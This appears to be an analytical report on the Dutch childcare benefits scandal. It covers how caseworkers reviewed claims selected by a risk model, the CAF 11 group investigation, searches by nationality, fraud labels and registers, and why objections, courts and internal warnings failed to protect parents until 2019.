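The comparison files for childcare came from the "high benefit, high risk" procedure, and those for rent came from people who already had an exception flag on their file from an earlier check. The rent comparison failed because caseworkers had sent a question letter in only 12 of those 600 cases. The earlier check was so recent that they often still had the papers, and in many cases they did no manual review at all. The researchers suggested that the childcare comparison could stand in for rent as well, since caseworkers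 had handled the rent and childcare claims selected by the model similarly. This is a makeshift substitute, so the evidence is stronger for childcare than for rent.

| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a high amount |
|---|---|---|
| Question letter | 448 of 600 (75%) | 499 of 600 (83%) |
| Letter made clear what the office needed | 441 of 448 (98%) | 490 of 499 (98%) |
| Full reply | 188 of 448 (42%) | 219 of 499 (44%) |
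| No reply or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 (49%) | 197 of 499 (39%) |
| Reminder after no full reply | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |
| Phone contact with the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 (16%) | 77 of 600 (13%) |
| Exception flag after the review | 233 of 600 (39%) | 186 of 600 (31%) |
| Objection or request for revision | 67 of 600 (11%) | 81 of 600 (14%) |
| Objection or request upheld | 46 of 67 (69%) | 51 of 81 (63%) |

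The researchers reported no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model. The childcare figures support this for most of the steps measured. Parents selected by the model were more likely to get a reminder and slightly less likely to have the same benefit year reviewed more than once (53 files against 67). The written instructions for the two routes did not differ notably either.

Caseworkers made phone contact in 140 of the 1,200 files from the model and in 83 of the 1,200 comparison files. This reported advantage is weaker than it looks, because two-thirds of the gap comes from the rent files, where the comparison had failed. The gap in the childcare files, 96 against 77, is small enough that it could be due to chance.

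The design also cannot show whether caseworkers chose severe outcomes more often for the model's claims than for the others. The researchers drew 100 stopped claims, 100 unchanged claims and so on from each route, so the sample would contain the same number of stopped claims from each route even if caseworkers had stopped the model's claims twice as often. The comparison covers only how caseworkers arrived at each outcome. For the same reason, the percentages in the table describe the sample, not all the claims that caseworkers reviewed.

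No one assessed whether the decisions were right. The researchers argued that the rules and the available information might have changed too much since then for a fair judgement. Van Baaren and Van der Heijden pointed out that caseworkers might still have been needlessly harsh on every group. They recommended a study of what harshness is and what causes it, which could look at work instructions, leadership, personal bias and the share of incorrect claims in a caseworker's pile. Equal treatment of two groups is little evidence that they were treated well when the office had selected both as high risk.

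### Silence, and what followed it

The childcare files from the model are more revealing when split by outcome. Each row below covers 100 files.

| Outcome | Question letters | No full reply | Reminders after no full reply | Exception flags | Objections or requests upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 92 | 88 | 6 | 91 | 21 of 30 |
| Cut by 45% or more | 83 | 30 | 18 | 49 | 11 of 16 |
| Cut by less than 45% | 74 | 27 | 19 | 26 | 1 of 4 |
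| Unchanged | 43 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Raised | 74 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 1 of 2 |
| Recognised victims (any outcome) | 82 | 57 | 15 | 57 | 9 of 11 |

In 88 of the 100 stopped claims, the parent had not answered the question letter or had answered only part of it. The files of 82 of these parents held no reminder. Only two parents had sent a complete reply. Caseworkers therefore usually stopped a benefit because papers were missing, and seldom because they had reviewed a full set of evidence and found it insufficient.

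Reminders were much more common where the caseworker only reduced the benefit. They may have prompted parents to send something and so keep part of the benefit, or caseworkers may have been more willing to remind parents who had already sent some of the papers. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

A parent's failure to answer is poor evidence of a false claim. The parent may have invented the childcare, but may also have moved, be unable to follow official Dutch or be afraid of the letter. When the office lost papers, it could also seem that a parent had never answered.

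The outcomes of objections suggest that many stops were mistaken or at least premature. Of the 100 parents whose benefit the caseworker stopped, 30 objected or asked for a revision, and the same office decided in favour of 21. Some of the 21 may have succeeded by sending the papers late, which would mean that the benefit had been due all along. Nobody reviewed the other 70 cases unless another process reopened them.

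Amnesty reports that parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer from the office. This can be true even though 98% of question letters were found to make clear what the office needed, because that finding concerns the first request and was made by the office's own staff. A parent could receive a clear list of documents and later get no explanation of which one was inadequate. Amnesty also draws partly on the ombudsman's inquiry into a group investigation of 232 families, in which staff followed a different procedure.

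The researchers' conclusion about nationality went further than their evidence allows. They found no reference to nationality or other sensitive personal data in any of the 2,400 files, and concluded that such data had played no part in the reviews. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had established in 2020 that caseworkers looked at an applicant's nationality in the benefits system when they reviewed selected claims. A caseworker who was influenced by it is unlikely to have written that down. The files rule out an open policy of noting nationality as a ground for a decision, but they cannot show whether it influenced caseworkers.

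### The exception flag

After a review, caseworkers put an exception flag on 39% of the childcare files the model had selected and 31% of the comparison files. The flag sent every later claim or change to manual review. A gap that large between two samples of 600 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It was the clearest disadvantage the researchers found for the model's group.

The gap comes from claims where the review went against the parent. Among parents whose benefit they stopped, caseworkers flagged 91 of the 100 selected by the model, compared with 51 of 100 on the high-amount route. Where the benefit stayed the same or went up, they flagged parents selected by the model less often than the others. The researchers mention one purpose of the flag that fits this pattern, which was to keep claimants from undoing the result of a review. Without a flag, a parent whose benefit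 had stopped could submit the same claim again online, and the system might pay it automatically.

That is a sensible precaution against someone who has invented a child. But for parents who had missed a letter, the obvious remedy of applying again with the right papers put them back in the same queue. The instructions for both routes left caseworkers to judge when a flag was appropriate. The researchers checked 184 flagged files from the model and found that caseworkers had recorded a reason in 177 of them.

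Caseworkers asked for more evidence in only 7 of the 233 flagged childcare files from the model and in none of the 186 comparison files. The researchers took this to suggest that the flags had a limited practical effect. But they did not measure delay, and under the office's procedure a change sent to manual review had to wait for a caseworker even if nobody asked the parent for anything. The office has since deleted all flags more than a year old and tightened the criteria for new ones.

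Formal suspicion of fraud was much rarer. Within a year of the review, the Benefits office had entered few of these people in the FSV, the register of fraud signals: 28 of the 1,200 in the model's files and 34 of the 1,200 in the comparison files. Caseworkers passed only eight of the 2,400 files to fraud teams or other supervision teams according to the study's text, or eleven according to its tables.

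The comparison leaves out the most damaging label, intent or gross negligence, which barred a parent from a personal repayment plan. The researchers could not see this label in the files they read, so their finding of no sign of later disadvantage does not cover it. An earlier count found 3,085 such labels after selection by the model, against 26,054 selected childcare claims, or about 12%. No equivalent figure exists for the high-amount route.

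### Why careful review could still do harm

Better administration could have fixed the faults described so far, such as skipped reminders and lost papers, but even a caseworker who made none of these mistakes could ruin a family.

Suppose the mother answers the question letter within a week and sends every document it asks for. The caseworker adds up her bank transfers and finds that the mother still owes €200 of her own share of the childcare bill. She phones the mother, who confirms it. The caseworker has the facts right and has been courteous, but she then applies the all-or-nothing rule, and the mother loses the whole year's benefit.

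More careful work would have made matters worse. If 100 parents each receive €10,000 a year and 30 of them have a small shortfall worth €200 in benefit, a careless caseworker who notices half of the shortfalls reclaims the full €10,000 from each of 15 families. That is €150,000 reclaimed to correct overpayments of €3,000. A thorough caseworker who notices all of the shortfalls reclaims €300,000 to correct €6,000. Both reclaim fifty times what was overpaid, but the thorough caseworker does so from twice as many families. Training, more time per file or a more accurate model would each have helped caseworkers find more of these shortfalls.

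A caseworker could correct the model's mistake if it had selected a faultless claim, but she could not change the rule that applied when a claim did have a fault. Human checks are usually justified on the grounds that a person will notice when a result makes no sense, and a caseworker may well have noticed that €10,000 was an absurd amount to charge for a €200 shortfall. But as long as the office held to its reading of the law, she had no power to charge a fair amount.

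Testimony from higher up suggests that the organisation's outlook did not encourage staff to look for a way round it either. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), the record of a sworn hearing before the parliamentary inquiry, former policy adviser Blansjaar recalls how the tax authority came to pay benefits. Officials had advised against it in 2002 because the tax authority specialised in collecting money, and paying it out was a different trade. They expected to deal with about a million households that they did not know and that had never had to file a tax return. They also feared that mistakes would leave these people without money.

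Blansjaar said that paying claims without checking them first went against the organisation's culture, and that former colleagues still found it incomprehensible. A manual review was a rare chance to check a payment before it went out. Caseworkers could easily have taken a missing document as a sign that the payment should not be made, though this is an inference. Blansjaar advised the head of the tax authority and was not a caseworker, and much of this testimony concerns the years before the model.

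The director of the Benefits office from 2011 to 2018 later expressed regret that many parents had got into trouble because the office reclaimed large sums that they could hardly repay or could not repay at all (Blankestijn, 2020, *Schriftelijke verklaring van G.H. Blankestijn*). This statement, written for an earlier parliamentary committee, is also a senior official's account and does not show how caseworkers felt about the decisions they signed.

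Caseworkers had some room to be lenient before the decision. They could phone a parent who had not replied, send a reminder, or leave off the exception flag. The files suggest that they did so sparingly, although the stop-reminder letter was an established procedure rather than an individual caseworker's choice. A phone call could help a parent who had missed a letter, but not one who had replied promptly and truthfully that she was €200 behind.

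## Group investigations and automatic fraud labels

Many parents came under suspicion although the model had not selected their claims. In a group investigation, officials who distrusted a childcare provider took action against all the parents who used it. The practice was older than the model. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of the first parliamentary committee on the affair, the Benefits office was already stopping and checking the benefits of whole groups of parents in its early years.

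In 2013 the tax authority gave this work its own team. After the Bulgarian fraud, State Secretary Frans Weekers visited the office with the head of the tax authority and the director of the Benefits office, and together they told staff they wanted a harder line. That summer a new management team for fraud created the *Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators* (CAF). A facilitator was someone who deliberately organised fraud on a large scale, such as the Bulgarian gang.

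The office also received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it saved the same amount every year by paying out less benefit in error. Its managers used that figure as a target until 2019. In its 2024 inquiry, the Tweede Kamer concluded that such arrangements led agencies to look for more fraud cases even where there were none.

Childminding agencies seemed to be natural targets because officials could cut off their income by stopping parents' benefit. A childminder (*gastouder*) looks after children at home, and the parent pays an agency, which takes a fee and passes on the rest. In late 2013, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, which made childcare policy, proposed using this method in a separate project against weak agencies. They would stop the benefit of parents whose paperwork had defects, so that the agency lost its income. They called such people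 "fraudulent parents", although they also noted that most agencies and parents had some fault in their contracts or timesheets. The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, approved the project and later testified that he had not realised he was agreeing to pursue agencies through parents' finances.

### The CAF 11 case

The best-documented group investigation is CAF 11. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017) reconstructs it for the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about public bodies. The report does not name the childminding agency, but an internal Ministry of Finance note identifies it as Dadim (Ministerie van Financiën, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers*, 2017).

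The figure of 232 families came from the agency, and the Benefits office could neither confirm nor deny it at the time. The government later told the Tweede Kamer that 235 parents had used the agency in 2014 and that the office had stopped the benefit for all of them. An internal evaluation of the case mentioned 317 citizen service numbers.

The office had received signals of possible misuse in 2012 and 2013, and the CAF recommended a closer look. Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament, told the Tweede Kamer that the signals in fact dated from 2011 and that the problems behind them were over by 2013. The municipal health service, which inspects childcare, had praised the agency in 2013 for fixing earlier shortcomings, but its public inspection reports were missing from the CAF 11 file.

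| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Inspectors visit 20 childminders unannounced and report missing or inconsistent timesheets at many of them |
| 21 May 2014 | Inspectors examine the agency's books and decide that most of the parents' files they sampled need further checks |
| 9 July 2014 | The office enters an end date of 1 September in its system for the parents' benefits |
| 15 July 2014 | A first letter tells parents that they will get no more childcare benefit for 2014 |
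| 21 July 2014 | A second letter asks them to bring evidence to the counter |
| 20 August 2014 | The payment for September does not arrive |
| 21 August 2014 | A formal decision confirms the end date for nearly all parents |
| 20 October 2014 | A fourth letter tells parents that they have no right to benefit for any part of 2014 |
| 21 November 2014 | A formal decision confirms this |

The inspectors who visited the childminders had recommended inviting each parent to the counter before judging any claim. That would have followed the Awir, under which the office first asks for evidence and sends a reminder. It may then suspend payment if it has a concrete reason for suspicion, and may end the benefit only once it has established that the parent has no right to it. In CAF 11 the office ended the benefits first, asked for evidence afterwards, and skipped the reminder and the suspension.

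When Van den Berg and colleagues asked why the office had not requested evidence first, it said it had wanted to prevent parents from "creating" the documents. They found this hard to follow, since a parent can forge a document at any stage, including after the benefit has stopped. The inspections had covered only 20 to 30 individual files, so the office had no evidence about most families except the name of their agency.

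The office's better argument was that continuing to pay a parent who had no right to the benefit would have increased the amount to reclaim. It estimated the benefit at stake at about €2.4 million a year. It therefore chose what it called a "soft stop", with an end date about six weeks after the first letter, so that the stop itself would not create debt for the months before September.

The soft stop put parents who were entitled to the benefit into the debt it was meant to prevent. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent had to pay the childcare bill for the entire period of care. Many could not pay it from September without the benefit. The office then decided that they had also lost their right to the benefit for January to August, and reclaimed it. The office estimated that the average family received about €10,300 a year, so eight months came to roughly €6,900. In many cases, the office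 also reclaimed the benefit for 2012, 2013 or both.

Parents who brought their papers to the counter often made no progress. Under an instruction placed in every file on 9 July, counter staff were to promise nothing and say only that colleagues would assess the documents. One counter employee noted that a couple had brought neatly arranged papers that seemed to be the right ones. The employee asked colleagues to ring if anything was missing. When the office decided that it needed more, it gave none of the parents a second chance to supply it. In its letters, the office wrote that parents had not sufficiently proved their payments, without naming the missing document or the month.

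The office later argued that parents could have worked this out from their own records, though with difficulty. That would be a reasonable answer to parents who had sent nothing, but many had provided every item listed in the second letter and could not tell which one the office had rejected.

The parents could not easily reapply either. The computer system rejected any new application from 1 September because it had recorded that date as the end of the old claim. According to the office, the system would have accepted an application from 2 September. The office deliberately did not tell parents this, on the grounds that it doubted their existing claims. The parents' lawyer disputed that later applications were accepted at all.

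About half the parents had left the agency by November 2014, according to the agency. Some had run up debts there, hoping that payments would resume. In March 2017, the Council of State ruled in one parent's appeal that the office had broken the rules on suspending benefits.

The inspectors finalised their report on the agency director's books in May 2016, but he did not receive it until that December, more than two years after his clients had lost their benefit. He disputed its findings. The Tweede Kamer found that the CAF, after consulting the tax authority's criminal investigators and the public prosecutor, had concluded that there was no fraud at the agency. The office pursued the parents despite that conclusion.

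### Eighty per cent guilty

Senior officials knew that this way of working would harm innocent people. In 2015 the leadership of the tax authority noted that it should inform politicians about the "dilemma" of the group approach, which it described as "80% wrong/20% right", and about its effect on the innocent 20%. The item stayed on the action list for a long time and then disappeared. The Tweede Kamer found no sign that anyone had acted on it and no figures to support the 80/20 ratio, which was an assumption.

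Under the assumption, 186 of 232 families would have had a faulty claim and 46 a sound one. If the true shares had been reversed, the office would have taken the same steps against 186 families with sound claims, and its procedure would not have revealed the error. A single percentage for a group also can't show which families had faulty claims.

The office later upheld the stop for nearly every parent in CAF 11, but this did not confirm its suspicions. A parent could lose over one missing document that the office had not named, and nobody got a second chance. An office that calculated its success rate from these results would have concluded that 80% was too low. The committee read the CAF's weekly reports as showing that staff thought it unlikely that parents had acted in good faith.

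The risk model was trained on verdicts reached under the same harsh rules, but reviews that found nothing wrong could at least lower its scores. The 80% figure had no such correction, and it was tied to a harsher measure. Parents the model selected normally kept receiving their benefit during the review, whereas CAF 11 parents lost theirs before anyone had looked at their files.

Peter Veld, then head of the tax authority, testified that he had accepted the group approach on condition that people could get wrong decisions corrected. This condition was defensible in principle, but it depended on clear letters and on prompt review of objections by someone who had not made the original decision. The committee found that parents had neither.

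### Searching by nationality

The model's citizenship indicator recorded only whether an applicant was Dutch, but staff who investigated organised fraud looked at people's specific nationalities, including any second nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) found three such practices in its 2020 investigation.

The broadest was a monthly count of all applicants by nationality. An employee ordered the database query on 9 July 2013 so that the office could notice a sudden rise in one group. According to the tax authority, a rise had no consequences by itself but could justify an investigation if it coincided with login details or citizen service numbers known from earlier fraud cases. In one email, a colleague proposed an overview by "ethnicity". The tax authority told the regulator that the colleague had meant nationality.

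The employee concerned had deleted the queries and their results, citing the new European privacy rules. One spreadsheet survived among an employee's own files and emails. The regulator therefore could not establish whether the query had really run every month, when the counts stopped or what anyone had done with the lists. It did have at least eight scorecards for the model, with dates and points.

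In the second practice, staff routinely responded to a fraud signal about a childcare provider by requesting data on all the parents involved, sometimes including the model's risk scores. From 2014 they summarised the parents' nationalities in a table in an internal document called the quick scan. They reasoned that organised fraud often involved people from the same surroundings, so a uniform group was more suspicious. Participants in a fortnightly meeting then chose the next step based on their experience, without fixed criteria.

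The theory has some logic, since a fraudster may well recruit among relatives or neighbours, but customers of a neighbourhood childminder will often share a background for innocent reasons. The AP found no evidence that the nationality data had ever helped an investigation. It also did not find that nationality had influenced the meeting's decisions in the minutes from March 2018 to April 2019. Staff collected the data largely out of habit. The standard request form included nationality, so all 213 queries between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019 returned it, whether or not it was needed.

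In two cases from early 2014, the office went further and retrieved data on all applicants of one nationality. The Arena case began with false deductions for charitable gifts in 120 to 150 tax returns, sent from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. Investigators thought that somebody was exploiting Ghanaians. The Benefits office then retrieved data on applicants with Ghanaian nationality, 6,047 of whom had applied for childcare benefit. That is at least forty times the number of suspect returns, and the AP never learned why the office searched so widely. The quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The tax authority said it had taken no further action against the group, but the AP could not verify this.

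The Beilen case started with even less evidence. Two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud investigation had become active again, so the office retrieved the records of all 363 Bulgarian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013. It classed 246 of them as risky and decided to summon them to the counter with their papers.

The AP ruled that all three practices were unlawful and discriminated by nationality, and called the two single-nationality searches extremely improper. It did not find racial discrimination proven, because it could not establish that the office had intended to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that effect. Management ended the use of nationality in these queries on 7 June 2019, eight months after staff removed citizenship from the childcare model.

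### Intent or gross negligence

A parent with a large debt to the office could ask for a personal repayment plan, under which the tax authority set a monthly amount the parent could afford. After two years it stopped collecting the rest, although it could still deduct money from benefits and tax refunds for three more years. The tax authority refused the plan if it considered it plausible that the debt was due to intent or gross negligence (*opzet/grove schuld*, O/GS).

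Parents with this label had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments. The couple with an income of €20,000, for example, owed €18,030 because they were €200 behind with their own share of the childcare bill. If they could spare €50 a month, a personal plan would have cost them €1,200 over two years, plus any later deductions. With the label, they had to pay €751 a month, or 45% of their income before tax. If they missed payments, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home, and in principle the collection had no end date. They could also lose access to debt counselling because of the label.

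A penalty this severe calls for some inquiry into what the parent knew and intended. In a February 2016 memo, officials proposed giving the label without any check to every parent who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, so that the office could quickly clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The government did not send the memo to parliament until November 2020, the day after the committee's last hearing. The Tweede Kamer could not yet establish whether the office had carried out the proposal.

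Amnesty International, citing parliament, treats €3,000 as the threshold the office applied. The committee's evidence partly supports this. Notes to the State Secretary in late 2019 confirm that the office used a threshold and therefore gave the label mainly to people who had to repay childcare benefit, because those debts were the largest. The committee does not give the amount or the years in which it applied.

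The amount a parent owed was poor evidence of intent, and hardly any evidence under the all-or-nothing rule, because a small shortfall could mean repaying the whole benefit. With a limit of €3,000, the couple would have been treated as culpable over a €200 shortfall, while someone granted €2,500 for the year could have invented the childcare and stayed below the limit. Parents on low incomes were more likely to exceed any such limit because they received the most benefit.

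Even when an official did judge a case, the label was often not much better founded. A common reason given in the 2019 notes was that parents had been late to report that childcare had ended, and many decisions had no second assessor. About two-thirds of all requests for a personal plan failed because of the label. Yet in November 2014 State Secretary Eric Wiebes told parliament that the tax authority refused a plan in cases of *proven* intent or gross negligence.

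Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority gave the fraud label to an estimated 25,000 to 35,000 people. When it later examined a sample, it judged 94% of the labels unjustified by the standards of 2020. If the sample was representative, that is at least 23,500 people. The 94% includes cases in which officials had failed to record a reason or explain it to the parent, so not all of these people were necessarily innocent, but the label still had little value as a test of fraud.

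The model received more scrutiny than the labels did. The office tracked the yield of its reviews while the model ran, but the government reported the 94% only in 2020, when the labels had been in use for years. Parents also lost the repayment plan without anyone first having to agree with the label.

### The register of fraud signals

The label applied to people who already owed money, whereas the FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*) was a register of suspicions. Staff throughout the tax authority used it from 2013, for taxpayers as well as benefit claimants. They could enter someone because of a tip or a request for information from another public body, without establishing any wrongdoing. When the tax authority switched it off in February 2020, it covered more than 270,000 people. Few of them can have been added because of the risk model, since the Benefits office seldom entered anyone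 after a review the model prompted.

Thousands of employees could look people up in the FSV, and an entry could count against someone who asked for a repayment plan or help with debts. The Data Protection Authority investigated the register separately and fined the tax authority €3.7 million in April 2022. It found that the tax authority had no legal basis for the register, had kept incorrect and outdated information in it for too long, and had not properly controlled access to it. In its 2024 inquiry, the Tweede Kamer cited the FSV as one of the cases in which officials left legal safeguards unused when they searched for fraud.

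People in the register did not know they were in it. If the tax authority turned someone down because of an old tip, that person had no reason to suspect the tip existed and so could not contest it. In 2021, after closing the register, the tax authority began sending letters to tell people they had been in it.

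## Why objections, courts and internal warnings failed, to 2019

A parent who disagreed with the Benefits office could object, then go to a district court and finally to the Council of State. Officials who saw something wrong could warn their managers or the minister. The National Ombudsman, the privacy regulator and parliament could ask questions from outside. People used all these routes, but until 2019 few parents got their money back through any of them.

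### Objections

The benefits office was supposed to answer objections to its decisions within six weeks but regularly took longer, sometimes eighteen months, according to the Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry. It had often already stopped the benefit, so the childcare bill kept growing while the parent waited. Some parents could no longer pay for childcare and risked having to give up work, and with it their right to the benefit.

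Managers caused part of the delay. When the office was about to miss its yearly savings target of €25 million, they ordered intensive checks on 2,000 more claimants and moved staff from the objections and appeals department to do them. The extra checks led to more disputes, which the department then had fewer people to settle.

The official who handled an objection had the power to reverse the whole decision, but the office often skipped the hearing and did not reconsider the case in full. Roeland Cooijmans, a judge at the Rotterdam district court, testified to the Tweede Kamer that the office did little at this stage to investigate the facts and did not consider whether the outcome was proportionate. Objections often succeeded after a caseworker had stopped a benefit, so the procedure could help a parent whose papers were missing. It did little for a parent who was €200 behind with her own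 share of the childcare costs, because the official applied the same all-or-nothing rule as the caseworker.

Missing papers could be hard to replace. Mohamed El Bali, who ran a childminding agency, said his clients received a small return envelope for a pile of documents almost as thick as a telephone directory. When papers sent by registered post disappeared, the office told him that something must have gone wrong with the scanning, and the parents had to send everything again, though some had no second copy. If the office lost the objection itself, the parent could also appear to have missed the six-week deadline.

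### Where the all-or-nothing rule came from

The Childcare Act specified what a parent had to do to receive the benefit, down to the details of the contract, but not what a parent lost by failing to meet a requirement. In December 2009 an employee of the office proposed an answer in a memo, which the Tweede Kamer quotes at length.

The memo contained two arguments. The first relied on the dictionary meaning of "contribution". The benefit is a contribution towards the cost of childcare, so a parent who pays nothing herself is receiving a full refund, which the law does not provide for. The second was arithmetical. If the parent doesn't pay her share, the childcare really costs less than the contract says, so both the benefit and her share should be lower. But she has not paid this smaller share either, so the cost falls again, and the calculation repeats until the benefit drops below €24 and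 the office pays nothing.

The reductions bring the allowance to zero only for someone who has paid nothing. The couple who owed €1,970 of a €20,000 bill paid all but €200 of their share. For them, the reductions stop at about 90% of the original bill, where their share equals the €1,770 they paid. They would have to repay about €1,830, which is a lot for a €200 shortfall but about a tenth of the €18,030 that the office would have demanded.

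The government's lawyer, the *landsadvocaat*, advised the office that month to judge the circumstances of each case. The lawyer also thought it defensible to set the benefit at zero first, as long as parents could then show they had incurred costs. The office chose to set the benefit at zero for anyone who could not prove they had paid their full share.

The Council of State accepted this reading in August 2011, in a case where the receipts did not match the payments and nobody had recorded the hours of care. Its president, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, told the Tweede Kamer about another case from that period, in which parents had received €60,000 in a year and could account for €1,600. In such a case, reclaiming everything differs little from reclaiming only the unexplained part. But from December 2012, the court applied the same reading to parents who could account for some of their costs and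 had left only their own share unpaid.

The second half of the rule came from Article 26 of the Awir, under which a parent owes the full amount the office reclaims. In a 2008 case about rent benefit, the court had decided that this article left the office no discretion. A small fault therefore reduced the entitlement to zero, and under Article 26 the parent had to repay the entire benefit.

### A parent who was €296.20 short

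The Council of State's ruling of 8 June 2016 is an example of how little it took. The Tweede Kamer gives the figures:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Childcare costs for the year | €9,589.20 |
| Benefit received | €8,313.00 |
| Parent's own share | €1,276.20 |
| Part of that share still unproven | €296.20 |

The parent could show a cash withdrawal of €290 and a signed statement that the childminder had received €296 in cash. This did not persuade the judges, because no receipts showed that the withdrawn money had gone to the childminder.

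In the same case the office had offered to overlook "rounding differences", and the court accepted this. The office compared the missing amount with the parent's own share of the cost, not with the total. The €296.20 was 3% of the total but 23% of the parent's share, so by the office's measure it was too large to pass as a rounding difference. Under the rule the parent stood to lose the full €8,313 benefit, 28 times the unproven amount. If the office had left the unproven €296.20 out of the costs and refunded the rest at the same rate, it would have reclaimed about €257.

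To justify the harsher result, the office told judges that if it reclaimed only the unpaid share, parents would have no financial reason to pay that share on time, because it could check so few of them. The concern about deterrence was fair, but a fine linked to the unpaid amount would have addressed it. The all-or-nothing rule also treated a parent who had paid in cash without a receipt like one who had never paid.

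### What the judges knew

Judges at both levels later complained that the office's files were incomplete. Cooijmans found that they contained too little to judge a case, and Van Ettekoven said his court often had to ask for more.

The judges also received wrong information about what would happen to parents after a ruling. When they asked, the office's representatives usually answered that a parent could get a personal repayment plan unless there had been intent or gross negligence, and would be out of trouble after 24 months. But the Tweede Kamer found that the office also deducted the debt from parents' rent and healthcare benefits, and ignored some of their other debts, such as student loans, when it calculated what they could afford. Many parents never got a plan because of the intent or gross negligence label. Van Ettekoven said that what officials told his court differed from what was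 really happening.

The limited information in the case files helps to explain why the Council of State underestimated the harm, but judges in Rotterdam had similar files and still refused several times to apply the rule. Some judges in The Hague also refused. Whenever the office appealed such a ruling, the Council of State overturned it.

In February 2014, at an informal meeting, two Rotterdam judges told members of the Council of State what the decisions did to parents. They also asked the Council to give better reasons when it rejected Rotterdam's rulings. Cooijmans remembered the room going silent. After that meeting, the Council of State could no longer blame its position entirely on what the office had left out. Its only reply was its next judgment on appeal, which dismissed Rotterdam's arguments without explaining why. From 2015, hardly any district judge departed from the rule.

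The office and the court each thought the other could have been more lenient. The office believed it had to follow the court's interpretation of the law, but Van Ettekoven told the Tweede Kamer that the office had always had room to depart from the strict approach. That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 ruling, in which his court wrote that the Awir contained no provision for waiving or reducing a reclaim.

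### October 2019 and the judges' accounts of their own part

The court accepted the office's allowance for rounding differences in 2016 and made further exceptions in 2017. Under one of these, parents whose benefit the office had stopped during the year had to pay only their own share of the bill, instead of all of it, to keep their entitlement for the remaining months. In April 2019 the court ruled that the office could not reclaim everything when only a small part of the costs was unpaid. On 23 October 2019, in two judgments, it dropped the all-or-nothing rule.

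From then on, the office had to consider proportionality twice. When it set the award, it could grant benefit for the part of the costs the parent had paid. When it reclaimed money, it could lower the amount if full repayment would have unacceptable consequences. For the parent in the 2016 case, the first step alone could have reduced the debt from €8,313 to a few hundred euros.

The court based this on a general principle of Dutch administrative law that a decision's harm must not be out of proportion to its purpose. Article 26 had not changed, so the Tweede Kamer concluded that the law had always left room for a milder reading. That seems right, since the court reached both results from the same text. According to the inquiry, the court changed course because several cases and publications by the Ombudsman and a government advisory council had made the scale of the problem clear. The Rotterdam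 judges had described the consequences for parents more than five years earlier.

Both levels of the judiciary reviewed their own conduct in 2021. A working group of the district courts acknowledged that only a small minority of judges had given parents more protection by departing from the strict line. The Council of State's review covered the office's arguments about deterrence and its representatives' statements about repayment. The Tweede Kamer thought it serious that in 2024 the Council of State still would not admit it had been wrong to approve the rule for years.

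Another high court had moved much faster in a related field. In November 2014 the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for social security, ruled that fines under a strict fraud law less than two years old had to be proportionate. But it went on treating the repayment of benefits as compulsory. The ruling is better evidence that judges could soften punishments than that they were ready to soften reclaims, which were not legally punishments.

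### Warnings from officials

Some of the clearest warnings came from within the government, before most of the damage was done. In October 2012, officials told State Secretary Frans Weekers about a pending case involving De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency whose clients had not really paid their own share. They warned that reclaiming the full benefit would leave a large group of parents owing one or two years' salary. On 17 December, Weekers agreed to reclaim only the unpaid share if the office won the case.

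Two days later, the court upheld the full reclaim. Officials then advised reclaiming everything after all, because the ruling left them no option they could see except to follow the law. The State Secretary could not make an exception without the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, which declined to change the scheme. Peter Veld, then head of the tax authority, delayed collection until June 2013. He told the Tweede Kamer he had learned that an official sometimes has to press the red button and refuse.

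Everyone involved knew about the consequences, which officials had predicted accurately. The minister responsible for carrying out the scheme preferred a milder solution. The office's win in court made that solution harder to adopt, because the court had now backed the office's interpretation that the full amount had to be reclaimed.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote the best-known internal warning in March 2017, the same month the Council of State ruled against the office in a case from the CAF 11 group investigation. Her memo concerned parents whom the office had wrongly accused of fraud. She called the organisation's conduct reprehensible and recommended compensation. The tax authority ignored her advice. Palmen could only advise, and the organisation she was criticising decided whether to compensate the parents.

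That September, Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, told parliament he had seen no evidence that parents had suffered serious needless harm. The memo became public only in October 2020, shortly before Palmen testified to the first parliamentary committee. In December 2024 she became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

### The Ombudsman and the privacy regulator

The Ombudsman had criticised group investigations before CAF 11. In early 2009 a few dozen parents and two childminding agencies complained that the office had suspended the benefits of all clients of a suspected agency without warning. The office had no specific suspicion against the individual parents, and its letters did not tell them they could object. In February 2010 the Ombudsman judged that the office had failed to inform the parents properly. Four years later the office stopped the benefits of the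 CAF 11 parents in much the same way.

The Ombudsman can investigate and recommend but cannot overturn a decision. In 2013 a deputy ombudsman had doubts about the nationality indicator, but the matter ended when the office gave an explanation. The Ombudsman's 2017 report on CAF 11 recommended apologies and some compensation for the parents, and the ministry conceded that the office had focused too much on preventing abuse. A year later, member of parliament Pieter Omtzigt pointed out that no parent had received an offer.

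The privacy regulator had stronger powers, but it began by asking the tax authority for an explanation. In April 2017 the regulator received a tip that the office was recording Dutch parents' second nationalities and perhaps using nationality to select people for checks. The tax authority replied in July that it had no data on second nationalities and did not select parents by nationality. It held such data at the time, and the model used citizenship as an indicator.

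In April 2019, 21 months later, the director of the Benefits office told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that these answers had been incorrect or not entirely complete. That month the regulator's staff had visited the office, questioned employees and examined its computer systems. They widened the investigation because of what they found. An inspection in 2017 could have uncovered the nationality indicator while the office was still using it.

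### Parliament

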